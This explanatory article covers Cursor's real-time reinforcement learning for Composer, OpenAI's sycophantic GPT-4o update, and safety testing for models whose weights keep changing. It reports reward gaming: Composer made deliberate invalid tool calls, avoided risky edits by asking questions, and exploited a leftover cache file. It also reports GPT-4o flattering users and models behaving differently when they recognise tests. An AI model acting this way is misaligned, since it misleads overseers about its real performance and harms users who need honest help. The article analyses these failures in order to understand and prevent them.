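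In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, two engineers explained why Cursor still needs the simulations. Federico Cassano led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov works for Fireworks, which provides some of the infrastructure. They said GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, which real users don't provide. Bad attempts outside simulation also waste customers' time, not just computing time, and people who dislike a model stop using it and so stop providing feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, and uses real-time RL only to refine a model that is already good.

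Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and users waited 10.3 percent less. If these are relative changes, an edit survival rate of 80 percent would rise to about 82 percent. Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many cycles the gains took. Faster replies may also have made users happier. The results are reasonable evidence that the loop can improve what it measures, but they don't show whether Composer reasons better.

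It isn't clear whether the loop is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) and *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) don't mention it. Cursor built Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include programmers' sessions with agents, so users' experience also reached those weights through ordinary training before release. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November.

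GitHub and Cognition also use feedback from users to improve their models, but neither describes a loop as fast as Cursor's. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Each candidate goes through offline tests, and engineers at GitHub and Microsoft try it in their own work. The most promising candidates then handle a small share of real requests. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, says that feedback from production directly drives its training runs.

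### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to avoid a penalty without doing better work.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

It may seem strange that training could reinforce an action by ignoring it. Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, and Cassano declined to discuss it, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds on 70 percent of all tasks, so the expected reward is 0.4. Each action's advantage is its reward minus 0.4:

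| Task | Chance of success | Average advantage of a real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | +0.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Hard | 20% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.4 |

On the hard task, real attempts usually turn out worse than expected, so training makes them less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100 percent, so the broken call becomes more probable even though nobody rewarded it. On the easy task the opposite happens, which would explain why the broken calls appeared where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor solved this by including broken calls as negative examples. With the numbers above, even a real attempt with a one-in-five chance of success then does better than a broken call.

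The second case was harder to fix because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. However rare edits became, the reward never began to favour them again. If a risky edit scores −0.2 on average and a question scores 0, asking always has the higher expected reward. The editing rate would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Cursor doesn't describe the new formula. The theory that relief reinforces worry involves a similar kind of avoidance.

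Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulations do. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will object. This argument is only partly convincing because it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. Cursor says it discovered the second problem through monitoring, not complaints. Users also miss some faults. A programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw for months, and the system would count the edit as a success.

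Simulated training has the same weakness. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the signature of a deleted function.

### Compared with learning from dopamine

Real-time RL resembles striatal learning in some ways that ordinary GRPO doesn't. It learns from real work done by the current policy, with a single attempt at each task. Without a group of attempts to compare, it has to estimate the expected reward another way, as a brain does.

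Users usually react within an hour of an edit, and the new weights take effect some hours later, whereas dopamine in the striatum has to arrive within a second or two of the activity it reinforces. As with GRPO, the delay itself does no harm, because the system keeps an exact record of what the model wrote.

Finding the step that deserved the reward is still difficult. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a form of self-distillation similar to SDPO. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. It then trains the model to act at that point, without the hint, as it would have with it.

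A striatal synapse can change after one outcome, but users' reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of them to improve its model. A person may undo a good edit because they have changed their mind. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, but it also gives each programmer's reactions almost no effect. Someone who rejects the same kind of edit ten times may see no change, or even more of these edits if other users like them. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would learn more from the feedback of their own users.

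Cursor also tests each change to Composer before it takes effect, so the company can discard a bad update. Brains lack this protection. When mice practised on the rotating rod with their D2 receptors blocked, the harmful changes affected their next attempt.

The loop may become less like a brain's as agents improve. If Composer works alone for several hours before a user looks at the result, feedback will be rarer, though clearer because the user will be judging finished work. Cassano therefore expects the time between updates to increase.

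### When users rewarded flattery

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval was a poor guide. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

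OpenAI trained the update in the usual way and released it with fixed weights, so the model did not learn during use. But one of the update's new reward signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. However, users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

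Approval was not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

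The checks before release failed for a related reason. The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a test based on approval can't easily catch a model that has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive test results.

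OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B test results were good.

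OpenAI made some of these changes with its next major model, GPT-5. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored the model's sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in reducing sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added new test sets, including one on emotional reliance, and compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model.

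OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred aspects of it. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. These users' preference for GPT-4o illustrates how hard it is to decide which preferences a model should learn from. It doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, since the restored model wasn't the update that OpenAI had withdrawn earlier.

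### What a safety test covers when the weights keep changing

Test results apply only to the version tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) warns that users of a model that learns during use may therefore be talking to a version nobody evaluated. At Cursor's fastest update pace, the version tested would be about 67 updates old by the time a two-week outside evaluation finished.

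The post's main example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Composer is easier to check because its updates come as separate checkpoints, and Cursor can give each one a quick test. But small losses can add up. Suppose a developer rejects any update whose rate of correct refusals is more than one point below the previous version's, and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 points. Every update passes, but after 50 updates the rate has fallen by 10 points. To catch this, the developer also has to compare each version with a fixed earlier one.

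The post describes three ways CodeBot might drift. It could learn about hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It could gradually refuse less, because people who object to a refusal often have a good reason. Or it could learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

These are mostly forecasts. There is good evidence that further training can damage old abilities, and refusing harmful requests depends on the same weights as everything else. The GPT-4o update makes it plausible that rewarding user satisfaction could also weaken refusals, but neither Cursor nor OpenAI reports that this happened. The concern about tests has more direct support, since Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. This behavior came from training before release, so it is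 a problem for fixed models too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post describes continual learning at scale in the most advanced models as still some way off.

Harmful learning is also harder to remove from weights than from notes. If an agent has saved bad advice in a note, someone can find the note and delete it. A change in weights may be spread across the network and mixed with useful learning, and there is no reliable way to remove only the harmful part. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but this also discards any improvements made since.

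Separate copies would add to the testing problem that personal adapters already pose. If a thousand organisations each had their own version, updated every five hours, there would be 4,800 new versions a day. A fault in one copy might not exist in the others, and investigators would need to know what that copy had learned and when. This too is a prediction, because Cursor has said only that it is exploring such versions.

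### Safeguards and the cost of waiting

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, but the GPT-4o update shows that these can fail. Releasing a version to a small group first limits how many people a bad update reaches. This works well for faults that users notice and dislike, but it didn't stop the GPT-4o update, which users liked. GitHub has its engineers use each candidate in their own work. Like OpenAI's expert testers, they add a different kind of judgement, but this helps only if the company listens to them. This testing would also be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

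Automatic tests can run on every version, but they detect only the problems they are designed to measure. Repeated testing may also teach a model to pass the tests, so developers need to keep the test sessions out of the training data. Other data that helps a model on a test can also get in by accident. Cursor found that Grok 4.5's training data had included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

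Rollback worked for GPT-4o, but OpenAI needed two days to recognise the problem, long enough for nine or ten updates on Cursor's schedule. If a fault built up gradually over those updates, the developer would have to work out which checkpoint was still safe. The Oxford Martin post recommends detailed logs of each update, which would make this easier.

Developers can also confine the learning to a LoRA adapter, which they can later remove. The changes may still be large. In the CLaaS experiment, an adapter greatly improved how well a model followed its rules under attack, and a bad reward could presumably cause a large change in the wrong direction.

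The Oxford Martin post also suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be evaluated again, and using separate parts of the network for safety behaviour and for learning. Developers could also monitor the internal features responsible for refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The post acknowledges that none of these methods is fully developed. An overall measure of drift could easily miss a large change in how a model handles a few rare but dangerous requests.

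Keeping the weights fixed has disadvantages too. A coding model that often introduces the same security flaw will keep doing so for all its users until the developer intervenes. A slow process would also have left the flattering version of GPT-4o in use for longer. But a developer can fix a model quickly without letting it learn automatically from users' reactions. OpenAI first gave GPT-4o a new system prompt, then restored an older set of weights. A developer could also check users' corrections and train on them every week, which would be slower than Cursor's loop but much faster than waiting for a new model.

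How often to update a deployed model on its users' reactions probably depends on how well users can judge the results. A programmer can usually run the code and undo a bad edit, so frequent updates are fairly safe for coding. Someone asking whether to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine may not discover for months that an agreeable answer was bad.
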